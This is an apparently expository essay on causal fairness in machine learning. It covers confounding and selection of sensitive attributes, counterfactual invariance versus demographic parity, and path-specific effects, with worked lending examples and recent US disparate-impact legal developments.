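The variable used for adjustment must not be an effect of the attribute. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, describe an imaginary college in which both departments admit students purely on qualifications. Half of the women and half of the men are qualified, and the college admits them. But department A admits 80% of its female applicants and 100% of its male applicants, while department B admits 20% of the women and 44.4% of the men who apply. Few men apply to department A, and all those who do are qualified. Because sex and qualifications both influence the choice of department, they become associated among the applicants to each department. Someone who adjusted for department would wrongly conclude that both departments discriminate against women.

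Comparing departments is still informative for other purposes. At another imaginary college, department A admits 80% of men and 20% of women, department B does the reverse, and the college admits 32% of each sex overall. Nothing causes sex in the graph, so these are also the admission rates under intervention on sex. The total effect of sex on admission is therefore zero, although sex strongly affects admission within each department.

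*Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks* (Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) builds this distinction into its method. It allows the sensitive attribute to have recorded causes, and describes demographic parity as similar to a zero total effect but "fundamentally different" from it. One of its networks imitates the causal graph of the data. A second shares the first network's parameters but omits the arrows into the attribute, which lets the method compare outcomes under the two interventions on the attribute instead of between the two observed groups.

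### Do race and sex have causes?

Many papers avoid the need for adjustment by assuming that nothing causes the sensitive attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) argues that education and salary cannot cause a person's sex, and considers the assumption often true of real datasets. Kusner and colleagues, who defined counterfactual fairness in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), also expect demographic attributes to be unconfounded with the outcome. Plečko and Meinshausen explain in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) that intervening on the attribute is then equivalent to conditioning on it, so requiring a prediction's distribution to stay the same under intervention is equivalent to requiring demographic parity.

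The argument from timing rules out later events as causes of race or sex, but not an earlier influence on both the attribute and the rest of a person's life. A graph with no arrow into A is therefore not enough to show that A is unconfounded, since an unrecorded common cause would not appear in it. Plečko and Meinshausen rule out such a cause by separately assuming that the noise terms are independent of one another.

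The assumption that the sensitive attribute is unconfounded is hard to defend for race. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that in the United States and many other Western countries a child's race is correlated with the family's education, socioeconomic status and the neighbourhood of birth. These factors are likely to affect almost anything measured later in the child's life. *Fair Enough?* (2023) gives the example of same-day delivery in Boston, where residents' ethnicity and the neighbourhood they live in share an earlier cause.

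One response is to treat the ancestors of the sensitive attribute as sensitive too. *Counterfactual Fairness* suggests that if race is protected and the mother's race is a cause of it, the mother's race should typically be protected as well. Fawkes and colleagues read this as a requirement and object that it only moves the problem back a generation, because the parents' race is correlated with the same kinds of family circumstances. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), one of the original authors, replies that it was never a requirement. He takes responsibility for a confusing paragraph and says that the choice of protected attributes is a value judgement, which the definition leaves open. His reply settles what counterfactual fairness requires, but it does not help a lender estimate a causal effect from its files, because the backdoor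 path through family and place remains whether or not anyone calls them protected.

Sex seems less likely to be confounded, because chance largely determines it at conception and boys and girls are born into the same families. But *Causal Fairness Analysis* mentions China's one-child policy, which mainly affected urban areas and shifted the sex ratio there towards males, so that sex became associated with place. The paper also finds associations in two standard datasets, all with p-values below 0.001. In COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, race is associated with age and sex. In Adult, a US census dataset on income, sex is associated with age and race. Being a woman does not change a person's race, so the association between sex and race in Adult must come from a common cause or from how people were selected into the dataset.

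The share of an observed gap attributed to confounding can depend almost entirely on the assumed causal graph. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) analyses a racial gap of about 25 percentage points in who receives a high-risk rating. It attributes the whole gap to spurious association, with direct and indirect effects of exactly zero. These zeros follow from the graph, which has no causal path from race to the rating. Their confidence intervals have zero width, which no finite dataset could produce. A graph with a path through, say, policing and prior arrests could lead to a very different conclusion from the same data.

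### Who gets into the data

An attribute that is random at birth may not be random in the lender's files, because the files contain only people who applied. Suppose that half of all men and half of all women have strong finances, and that sex has no effect on finances. Men apply for a loan at a rate of 80%, whatever their finances. Women apply at a rate of 80% if their finances are strong, but only 20% if they are weak, because the rest expect a refusal. Then 50% of male applicants and 80% of female applicants have strong finances.

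An encoder that accurately encodes financial strength will therefore fail the independence test, although sex has no effect on its output. To pass, it would have to underrate some financially strong women or overrate some financially weak men. If the lender knew how often each kind of person applies, it could correct the figures by counting each financially weak woman in its files four times. But it cannot learn these rates from its files alone, because they contain only people who applied.

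Fawkes and colleagues study this problem for birth sex. They are willing to suppose that sex, but not race, is close to random in a whole population. They prove that sex is still ignorable in a selected dataset only if it changes everyone's chance of selection by the same factor. The loan example fails this condition because being a woman leaves the chance of applying unchanged for people with strong finances and cuts it to a quarter for people with weak finances.

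The sensitive attribute is ignorable if the dataset covers everyone, as a census might, or if it is a random sample. Otherwise the influences on selection would have to balance exactly, and Fawkes and colleagues see no obvious reason why they should. Their example is American law school applicants. If sex were ignorable, the men who applied would still have gone to college and taken the admission test had they been born female, and they would have obtained the same spread of grades and scores as the women who did apply. This is plainly false for the 1950s, since most men at college then would probably not have gone had they been born female.

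The condition sometimes conflicts with known facts about a dataset, as it does for Adult, one of the datasets researchers most often use to test fair representations. Adult includes everyone in the census data who meets certain criteria, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. Fawkes and colleagues estimate that a woman in the general population is only 0.475 times as likely as a man to be included. If sex changed everyone's chance of inclusion by the same factor, a woman who meets the criteria, and so has a chance of 1, would have had a chance of 1/0.475, or about 2.1, had she been male. No probability can exceed 1, so sex is not ignorable in Adult. A dataset that passes this test may still be badly selected.

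*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) goes further and holds that being in such a dataset is almost always an effect of the protected attribute. Silva agrees that selection is extremely important but argues that Fawkes and colleagues do not go far enough, because selection often changes between training and use. For the lender, an advertising campaign could therefore break the link between independence and causal effect even if the encoder did not change.

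### A test with edited photographs

In most fairness datasets, researchers cannot intervene on the sensitive attribute, so they have to argue about which causal graph is right. Photographs are a partial exception, because software can change how a face looks. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) used such edits to check whether a classifier whose predictions stay the same after the edit also treats the observed groups alike.

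The face photographs came from two collections, CelebA and LFW. The classifiers had to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. An image editor that follows written instructions altered the sex-related features of each face, producing 720 pairs of original and edited images from CelebA and 632 from LFW. Five people judged whether each edit had correctly changed features such as facial hair, jawline and brow ridge while leaving the rest of the face unchanged. Pairs needed at least three favourable votes to be kept, which left 230 from CelebA and 144 from LFW. Five other people then found that the edit had correctly changed the apparent sex in about 97% of the remaining CelebA pairs and 99% of the LFW pairs. Hair colour stayed the same in about 96% of the CelebA pairs, and smiling in about 94% of the LFW pairs.

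Counterfactual disparity is the percentage of pairs in which the edit changes the classifier's answer. The equalized-odds gap, measured on the original test photographs, is the largest difference between the sexes in how often the classifier gives a particular answer to people with the same true label. Jung and colleagues compared ordinary training with counterfactual pairing, which penalizes the classifier for representing a photograph and its edited version differently.

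| | Accuracy | Counterfactual disparity | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary training | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 |
| CelebA, counterfactual pairing | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 |
| LFW, ordinary training | 90.85 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| LFW, counterfactual pairing | 89.77 | 9.20 | 8.74 |

On CelebA, pairing removed about three-quarters of the classifier's sensitivity to the edit, while the gap between the observed groups grew. The improvement is about 18 fewer changed answers across 230 pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is the same on LFW. Anthis and Veitch proved in 2023 that counterfactual fairness implies equalized odds under certain conditions on the causal graph, including that there is no backdoor path from the attribute to the input.

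Jung and colleagues think that hair length provides such a path. In a photograph, the sensitive attribute is a set of visible traits, such as a beard or a heavy brow. These traits correlate strongly with hair length but do not cause it, so a correct edit of them leaves the hair unchanged. A classifier that uses hair length to predict blondness can therefore give the same answer before and after the edit but different answers for men and women as groups, as with the encoder that used only the district of birth.

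To test the explanation, they edited hair length instead. This changed 15.27% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 20.37% of those made by the classifier trained with pairing. Apparently, when training made sex-related features useless, the classifier relied more on the next most convenient clue. An experiment with artificial data supports this. Jung and colleagues added two kinds of visual noise to ordinary pictures, one standing for sex and the other for hair length, and controlled how often they occurred together. The more strongly the two were correlated, the worse pairing did on equalized odds, although it still made the classifier insensitive to the noise that stood for sex.

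As a remedy, they also trained a new classifier to represent both versions of a photograph as the average of the two representations produced by an ordinary classifier, which depends less on hair. On CelebA, this reduced the equalized-odds gap to 13.23 and the share of answers that changed with hair length to 10.85%. Counterfactual disparity was 4.44, a little worse than with pairing alone, and accuracy was 93.08.

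The study measures equalized odds, so it does not directly test whether the representation is independent of sex. The interpretation of its result also depends on what A stands for. If A is a set of facial traits, hair length is confounded with A, and its influence is not an effect of A. If A is the person's sex, hair length is one of its effects through social custom, and an edit that leaves the hair unchanged makes only part of the intervention.

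## Counterfactual invariance: the same result for each individual

Suppose race is unconfounded and the lender has made Z independent of it, so race has no total effect on Z. A rejected applicant may still ask whether the lender would have approved them had their race been different. Independence and a zero total effect are not enough to determine this, because they describe distributions of Z across applicants, and an individual applicant's Z could still depend on their race.

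In the solved form of the model, Z = g(A, U), each applicant corresponds to a value of the noise U. Write Z(a) = g(a, U) for the representation the applicant would have if their race were a. Z is counterfactually invariant if, for every pair of values a and a′,

P(Z(a) = Z(a′)) = 1.

Statisticians call this the almost-sure version, because it allows exceptions only among a set of people with probability zero.

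### Counterfactual fairness and its variants

Kusner and colleagues stated a similar requirement for predictions in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for all values of x, a, a′ and y,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Checking counterfactual invariance for one person takes three steps. Suppose income in thousands of dollars is X = 50 − 10A + U, and a firm approves anyone with an income of at least 50. An applicant with A = 1 earns 45.

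1. Abduction: find the noise that fits the facts. Here 45 = 50 − 10 + U, so U = 5.
2. Action: replace the equation for A with A = 0.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream with the same noise. Income becomes 50 + 5 = 55.

The firm rejects this applicant but would have approved them had they belonged to the other group. Comparing them with a real applicant who has A = 0 and also earns 45 would not reveal this, because that applicant has U = −5 and is a different person.

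Later papers differ in which facts about the person they condition on. *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2024) requires Ŷ(a) and Ŷ(a′) to have the same distribution among people who share the observed facts W = w. If W is empty, this is interventional invariance. At the other extreme, *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) requires the two predictions to be equal almost surely.

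Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that almost-sure invariance implies the distributional version for every choice of W, but the converse holds only if W fixes the actual prediction. If W fixes an applicant's actual prediction at 1, the counterfactual prediction can have the same distribution only if it is also 1. A predictor that is a fixed function of X and A is therefore counterfactually fair exactly when it is almost surely invariant. A predictor that adds its own randomness may be counterfactually fair without being almost surely invariant.

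### From individuals to distributions

Almost-sure invariance implies interventional invariance. If Z(a) and Z(a′) are equal with probability 1, they have the same distribution. The distribution of Z(a) is that of Z under do(A = a), so race has no total effect on Z. If race is also unconfounded, Z has this same distribution in every observed group and is therefore independent of A.

With confounding, a counterfactually invariant representation can still be statistically dependent on the sensitive attribute. An encoder that returns only the district of birth is counterfactually invariant, since a different race would not change where the applicant was born, but its output still differs between racial groups with different mixes of districts. Within each district, the output is independent of race. Fawkes and Evans prove that counterfactual invariance implies this conditional independence for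 every valid adjustment set, meaning any set of variables for which the adjustment formula gives the right answer.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) uses the case where nothing confounds sex with admission as a test of counterfactual fairness. In that case, unequal admission rates are enough to refute counterfactual fairness, but equal rates do not establish it.

### A zero effect that changes everyone

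Let X indicate whether an applicant has a steady job, and suppose X = A xor U, where U is a fair coin independent of A. The encoder copies X, so Z = A xor U. Half of all applicants have Z = 1 whether we set A to 0 or to 1, so race has no total effect on Z, and Z is independent of A. But Z(1) = 1 − Z(0) for every applicant, so if a firm approves those with Z = 1, changing any applicant's race would reverse the firm's decision.

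In the earlier example with Z = A xor C, the lender could discover the effect by looking within each district. It cannot do the same here because U is unrecorded. A second world in which X = U, so that race affects nobody's employment, would produce the same data and the same results in an experiment that assigned race by lottery. The lender therefore does not know which equation governs employment, even though it knows its own encoder perfectly.

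The problem can occur with continuous variables as well as binary ones. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) gives an example in which both groups have the same distribution of a continuous feature, so every predictor based on it satisfies demographic parity. But changing a person's group changes their value from x to 1 − x.

### Four kinds of applicant

Fawkes and Evans calculate how much the data leave open when A and Z are binary and A is unconfounded. However complicated U may be, all that matters is how it makes an applicant's Z respond to A. There are four possible responses:

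- always 0
- always 1
- copy, so that Z = A
- flip, so that Z = 1 − A

Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares with Z = 0 among applicants with A = 0 and A = 1, and let λ be the share of applicants who are "always 0". An applicant with A = 0 has Z = 0 if they are "always 0" or "copy", so the share of copiers is p₀ − λ. An applicant with A = 1 has Z = 0 if they are "always 0" or "flip", so the share of flippers is p₁ − λ. Everyone else is "always 1". The share of people whom race does not affect is therefore

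P(Z(0) = Z(1)) = 1 − p₀ − p₁ + 2λ.

The data determine p₀ and p₁ but not λ, which can take any value that leaves no share negative. If p₀ = p₁ = 0.5, it can be anything from 0 to 0.5:

| Type of applicant | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Always 1 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Copy | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Flip | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Unaffected by race | 0% | 50% | 100% |

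The xor example is the case λ = 0. No data on A and Z could distinguish this case from those with other values of λ, even if A were assigned by lottery.

Lopsided rates narrow the possible values of λ. If 90% of each group has Z = 0, then λ must lie between 0.8 and 0.9, so race leaves Z unchanged for at least 80% of applicants. But when λ = 0.8, nobody is "always 1", so every applicant with Z = 1 would have had Z = 0 had their race been different. A firm that approves those with Z = 1 would then have rejected every one of them had their race been different, even though most of its decisions would be the same either way.

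A nonzero total effect, by contrast, limits how many people can be unaffected. For any representation, the share of people whose Z depends on which of two races they have is at least the total variation distance between the two interventional distributions, because a set of values of Z can become more likely only if the change of race moves people into it. In the lender's original figures, 55% of applicants have a high income under do(A = 0) and 45% under do(A = 1), so race changes the income band of at least 10% of applicants. Given only these totals, the share could be as high as 100%. Applying the same calculation within each district lowers the upper limit to 70%, because the split between high and low incomes is more uneven there. Recording more about applicants can therefore narrow the range, but seldom to a single figure.

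### Why independence gives no bound

Fawkes and Evans use the example with p₀ = p₁ = 0.5 to prove that no set of independences implies any bound on the share of unaffected people, even for a binary Z. They embed the example in a larger model and generate all the other variables independently, so every independence that a lender might test holds, while λ remains free.

They also prove that, among discrete models satisfying the independences that invariance implies, the counterfactually invariant ones have measure zero. In the table, for instance, λ can take any value in an interval, but only λ = 0.5 gives invariance. A value drawn at random from that interval would equal 0.5 with probability zero.

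*Counterfactual Fairness* shows that an encoder is counterfactually invariant if it uses only non-descendants of A (variables not downstream of A). Fawkes and Evans show that in almost all discrete models, no other encoder is counterfactually invariant. In those models, if every input is downstream of race, the encoder must be constant to be invariant.

Suppose the encoder f receives race, A, and an income band. Suppose also that for every pair of bands x and x′, at least a few applicants would be in band x if A were 0 and in band x′ if A were 1. For those applicants, invariance requires f(x, 0) = f(x′, 1). Since this must hold for every pair, f always returns the same value. The encoder can return different values only if the causal model gives some pair a probability of zero.

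Fawkes and Evans give an example of such a model, in which the attribute adds exactly 2 to X for everyone, so an encoder that outputs only whether X is odd or even is invariant. "Almost all" excludes this model as a special case, but the case can't be dismissed as improbable when there is good reason to believe that an effect is the same for everyone. The theorem also concerns exact invariance, so it does not rule out a useful encoder whose output depends on race for only 1% of people.

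### What additive noise assumes

Models with continuous variables often build in an effect that is the same for everyone. In an additive-noise model, X = m(A) + U, where m(a) is a number for each group and U is independent of A. An encoder that receives race can return

Z = X − m(A) = U,

which race does not affect, even though X is downstream of race. In the income example, this amounts to adding 10 to the income of everyone with A = 1 and then subtracting 50 from everyone's.

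The encoder is invariant because the same number U appears under both interventions. Anyone who earns 55 when A = 0 would earn exactly 45 when A = 1. The assumptions rule out almost every other pair of incomes, and the excluded pairs are the ones that forced the discrete encoder to be constant.

Counterfactual invariance requires an assumption that no experiment can check. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, illustrates this with an imaginary drug trial. The health outcome at dose t is normally distributed around an average m(t), with a variance of 1. Alice received a dose of 4 and had an outcome of 5, well below the average of about 7.8 for that dose. What would her outcome have been at a dose of 6, where the average is about 9.7?

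If a patient's noise term is the same at every dose, Alice would have stayed equally far below average, with an outcome of about 6.9. De Lara's second model reverses the sign of the noise for doses above 5, so Alice would have been equally far above average, with an outcome of about 12.6. Since a normal distribution is symmetric, the two models predict the same data and the same result for every randomized trial. They differ only in which outcomes belong to the same person.

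A weaker assumption than additivity is enough to choose between such models. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) proves that the data determine the counterfactuals if the noise is independent of the cause and the outcome always rises with the noise, or always falls with it. People then keep their rank in the outcome when the cause changes. This assumption too concerns pairs of outcomes that nobody can observe together. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) examines what models must have in common to give the same counterfactuals when the outcome need not always rise or always fall with the noise.

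Even if people keep their rank, independence does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. Suppose race A is unconfounded and the encoder sets Z to an applicant's income percentile within their own group if A = 0, and to 100 minus that percentile if A = 1. Z is uniformly distributed in both groups, so it is independent of A, but an applicant at the 90th percentile would get 90 if A = 0 and 10 if A = 1.

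To exclude this, suppose also that Z is a single number that never falls as income rises within a group. An applicant at the 90th income percentile then receives the 90th percentile of Z for whichever race we assign. If Z has the same distribution under both interventions, these two values are equal, and the same holds at every other rank. So for a single income variable, independence is equivalent to counterfactual invariance if race is unconfounded, people keep their income rank when race changes, and Z never falls as income rises within a group, which is the only one of these conditions the lender can enforce.

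### The claim that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) described counterfactual fairness as a counterfactual analogue of demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) made a much stronger claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, and Silva wrote a reply to refute it.

Rosenblatt and Witter assume that the latent variables U are independent of the protected attributes, because no observed variable causes U by definition and nothing causes the protected attributes in any causal model they knew of. Silva answers that the early papers kept their examples simple because they were introducing new concepts, and that confounding and selection are core problems for any causal model.

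From this premise, Rosenblatt and Witter derive demographic parity by averaging the counterfactual fairness equation over the people in each group. Silva accepts this derivation when the attribute is unconfounded and the predictor uses only the noise terms. The derivation can fail if the predictor also uses earlier characteristics associated with the attribute, such as the district of birth.

The real disagreement is about the converse. Rosenblatt and Witter's theorem is that anyone can modify a predictor Ŷ′ that satisfies demographic parity into one that is counterfactually fair. The modification is as follows:

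- Define the latent variable as the old prediction, u = Ŷ′(x, a).
- Let the new predictor return u.

Demographic parity makes u independent of A, as the premise requires. Setting A to another value leaves u unchanged, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair. But it gives everyone the same prediction as before. The modification changes only the causal model, in which the old prediction is now a trait that people have regardless of their race. In the xor example, changing anyone's race originally flipped the variable, but in the modified model race cannot affect it.

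Rosenblatt and Witter say that they consider the case in which the analyst can choose the causal model. They acknowledge an earlier result that a predictor satisfying demographic parity need not be counterfactually fair when someone else specifies the model. In the case they consider, their claim is correct for an unconfounded attribute. The proof leaves out an equation for X, but we can easily supply one for a deterministic predictor. For a person with latent value u and group a, we draw X from the people in group a whose prediction is u. The resulting model fits the data, and the prediction is u whichever group we assign.

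Silva shows that other models fit the data equally well and make the same predictor unfair. Let X₀ and X₁ be the values of X that a person would have under the two interventions, and suppose they are jointly normal with means μ₀ and μ₁, standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, and correlation ρ. The predictor standardizes X within each group:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A.

This score has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. If a person with A = 0 and a score of y had belonged to the other group, their score would have been normally distributed with mean ρy and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ = 1, the score stays the same and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0, the counterfactual score is independent of the actual one, and if ρ = −1, the score changes sign. The data determine the means and standard deviations but not ρ, because we never observe both X₀ and X₁ for the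 same person.

Silva says Rosenblatt and Witter make the mistake of reification, treating a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. I think this criticism is right about the paper's title, but not about its theorem read narrowly. Showing that some causal model would make a decision fair does not answer the rejected applicant, because what their income would have been had their race been different does not depend on which model the analyst prefers.

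The dispute also affects how to read the paper's experiments. Rosenblatt and Witter report that two simple algorithms beat three existing methods for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and efficiency. One of the simple algorithms standardizes outcome labels within each group, much as Silva's predictor standardizes X, so it achieves demographic parity when the labels are normally distributed. But whether it treats individuals the same depends on something like ρ. Its better-founded advantage is that it preserves the order of people within each group, which Rosenblatt and Witter value because it makes decisions more transparent.

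The equivalence claim still appears in work published after the reply. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) presents it as established and uses it as an argument against counterfactual fairness.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) connect counterfactual fairness to demographic parity more carefully in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. In their running example, a student's ability, V, is independent of gender. Coursework depends on ability, gender and luck, such as having a distracting neighbour. To construct a counterfactual, they keep the student's ability but redraw the luck. Assuming that coursework and gender together reveal ability, they prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among students of equal ability.

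The result depends on which part of the noise counts as part of the person. In the xor example, Z passes if U is luck, because redrawing U hides the flip, but fails if U is ability, because students with U = 0 have Z = A. Counting all of the noise as part of the person gives almost-sure invariance again, and counting none of it gives only ordinary demographic parity.

### Which independence to test

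A counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy certain independences, so a developer can at least reject predictors that violate them. Veitch and colleagues showed that which independence must hold depends on how the data arose. Let Y be the true outcome and f(X) the prediction.

If X causes Y, and the data were not selected on A and Y, invariance implies f(X) ⊥ A, which is demographic parity. In one of their examples, X is a product review, A is its sentiment, and Y is how many readers find it helpful. The implication holds even if A and Y share a common cause, for instance if books receive both kinder reviews and more "helpful" votes than other products.

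If Y causes X, invariance implies f(X) ⊥ A | Y, which is equalized odds. Suppose the task is to infer a reviewer's star rating from the text of a film review, and A is the film's genre. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror, a predictor that uses no genre information will still give romantic comedies higher scores on average. Forcing the averages to be equal would discard information about the ratings. But among reviews with the same rating, the predictor's scores should not depend on genre.

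Veitch and colleagues recommend adding a term to the training loss that penalizes violations of the appropriate independence. They acknowledge that this independence is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, and regard it as the closest proxy available from observational data. They also report that the penalty works well for text classification. Fawkes and Evans's result is consistent with such experiments, but it means that the success must come from something besides the independence itself, such as the structure of the texts or the kind of predictor that training tends to produce.

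### A sufficient condition, and what it costs

Quinzan and colleagues offer a condition that does guarantee invariance, in their distributional sense. It uses observed variables S that form a valid adjustment set for the effect of A and W on the outcome. The main requirement is

Ŷ ⊥ (A, W) | S.

They also assume that the causal graph is known and that the equation for each feature in W is injective in its noise term, so different noise always gives a different value. Abduction then recovers the noise exactly. A 2023 preprint by Quinzan and colleagues calls this assumption strong and untestable, while the published version stresses that it covers many common models, including additive-noise models.

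Fawkes and Evans proved that independences cannot guarantee almost-sure invariance. Quinzan and colleagues reconcile their result with this proof by explaining that their notion of invariance is weaker and that they add an assumption about the equations. Fawkes and Evans also prove that independence and distributional invariance coincide when the facts held fixed form a valid adjustment set.

But injectivity alone does not ensure that a predictor independent of A gives each individual the same result when A changes. The equation X = A xor U is injective, since A and X together determine U, yet a predictor that copies X is independent of A and flips for everyone when A flips. Requiring Ŷ to also be independent of the features in W, which here include X, excludes this predictor.

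That condition is very restrictive, because if Ŷ is a fixed function of variables in A and W and is also independent of them given S, it cannot vary once S is known, so it must be a function of S alone. If a lender's adjustment set is the district of birth, for example, the guarantee would cover only decisions based on district. This agrees with Fawkes and Evans's finding that invariant functions almost always use only non-descendants of A. A predictor that satisfies the condition only approximately can use more information, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is exactly invariant.

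### Matching causal graphs to group measures

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, go further and state when counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group measure. They assume that nothing confounds A, and that the association between A and Y is purely spurious: once A is known, only the part of X that A does not affect helps to predict Y. A counterfactually fair predictor uses only that part. The matching measure depends on how bias enters the data:

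- Measurement error: police bias makes officers more likely to record crimes by one group, although the groups offend equally. The match is demographic parity.
- Selection on the label: both having a disease and having a higher socioeconomic status make people more likely to have lab work done, and so to appear in the data. The match is equalized odds.
- Selection on the predictors: a person's finances and group affect whether they choose a certain bank, and only its customers appear in the data. The match is calibration, meaning that people with the same prediction have the same average outcome in each group.

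The last of the three is closest to the lender's situation. In the earlier example, where women with weak finances rarely apply for loans, an accurate measure of financial strength fails the independence test. If repayment depends only on finances, men and women with the same measured strength still repay equally often, so the measure passes the calibration test.

Anthis and Veitch tried this out on the Adult income data, with a simulated protected attribute and each kind of bias added artificially. They trained counterfactually fair predictors and measured the gaps between the groups:

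| Bias added | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, the gap is close to zero only for the measure that the theorem predicts. But the experiment started with fair predictors, so it tests only whether counterfactual fairness implies the group measure.

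The converse assumes faithfulness, which excludes the xor example and every other case in which Z depends on A for individuals but not in distribution. A lender that trains its encoder for independence cannot safely rely on the converse, because such training can produce exact cancellation, which violates faithfulness.

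## Effects along separate paths: cancellation and permitted influences

Under counterfactual invariance, an applicant's Z would be the same if their race were different. Race may still influence Z along several causal paths, as long as the influences cancel out. In the following two examples of this, A is unconfounded and amounts are in thousands of dollars.

Suppose members of group 1 tend to live in an expensive city, which raises both their income X1 and their rent X2 by one unit. The encoder returns income after rent:

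- X1 = A + U1
- X2 = A + U2
- Z = X1 − X2 = U1 − U2

The path through income contributes +1 and the path through rent contributes −1, so Z is the same for each applicant under either intervention.

Now suppose instead that members of group 1 inherit two units more, which adds to their savings M. The encoder subtracts the advantage:

- M = 2A + U
- Z = M − 2A = U

The path through savings contributes +2. Race also enters the encoder directly, and that path contributes −2.

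This is the usual recipe for a counterfactually fair representation, as in the earlier additive-noise example. But if two applicants each have savings of 5, the one with A = 0 gets Z = 5 and the one with A = 1 gets Z = 3, so a lender that requires Z to be at least 4 approves only the first. The rejected applicant can point out that the lender approved someone of a different race with identical savings. The lender can reply that the rejected applicant would also have had Z = 3 with A = 0, because their savings would then have been 3. Both statements are true because the applicant is comparing two people with the same savings and the lender is comparing one person under two interventions on A.

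This complaint does not apply to the rent encoder, because it never receives race and gives the same output to people with the same income and rent. But as with the savings encoder, the effects of race cancel only as long as their sizes stay the same. If the income advantage disappears but the difference in rent remains, Z becomes U1 − U2 − A, and members of group 1 score one unit lower because of their race.

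### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The applicant's complaint and the lender's reply correspond roughly to two doctrines in US law, which *Causal Fairness Analysis* explains. Disparate treatment means using the protected attribute in a decision. One way to prove it is to show that a similarly situated person outside the protected class would have fared better. Disparate impact means that a practice neutral on its face harms a protected group. A defendant can answer such a claim by showing "business necessity", meaning that the practice is relevant to the business.

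The paper links disparate treatment to the direct effect of the attribute. On that reading, a lender that uses savings alone avoids disparate treatment but may have to justify a disparate impact. If the lender uses M − 2A instead, it removes the impact by treating people with the same savings differently.

Federal agencies have recently retreated from disparate impact. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the doctrine from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change took effect on July 21, 2026, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in October to stop it, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, which Rouzer (2026) wrote for one of the groups representing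 them.

In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. That opinion binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which asked for it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It does not amend the Civil Rights Act or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). Fourteen state attorneys general have promised to keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other areas (Smith, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026).

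Removing race from the encoder's inputs may not settle the legal question. The National Law Review article warns that employers risk disparate-impact claims if they leave a disparity in place, but may appear to be making decisions based on race if they change a practice because of its racial outcomes. Training an encoder to equalize racial groups is such a change, even if the finished encoder never receives race as an input.

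In a pending Supreme Court case, parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, say the school district designed a race-neutral admissions policy to disadvantage Asian American children. Lower courts dismissed the case because these children's share of admissions was not below their share of applicants. The justices will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). If the Court decides that a group need not show such harm, equal outcomes would also be a weaker defence for a lender, at least where similar rules apply.

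### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

To measure what each path contributes, let M stand for the mediators, the variables that carry the influence of A to Z. Write Z(a, M(a′)) for the value Z would take if the encoder received race a but the mediators had the values they would have under race a′. For a change from A = 0 to A = 1:

- The direct effect compares Z(1, M(0)) with Z(0, M(0)). Race changes for the encoder, but the mediators stay as they were.
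- The indirect effect compares Z(0, M(1)) with Z(0, M(0)). The mediators respond to the change, but the encoder receives the old race.

In the savings example, Z(a, M(a′)) = 2a′ + U − 2a, so the direct effect is −2 and the indirect effect is +2.

A path-specific effect generalizes both definitions. We send the new value of A along chosen paths and the old value along the others. In the rent example, sending A = 1 only through income gives (1 + U1) − U2, one unit more than U1 − U2. Sending it only through rent gives one unit less than U1 − U2.

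Direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect if both start from A = 0, because race may change how much the mediators matter. The following identity always holds:

Z(1, M(1)) − Z(0, M(0)) = [Z(1, M(0)) − Z(0, M(0))] + [Z(1, M(1)) − Z(1, M(0))].

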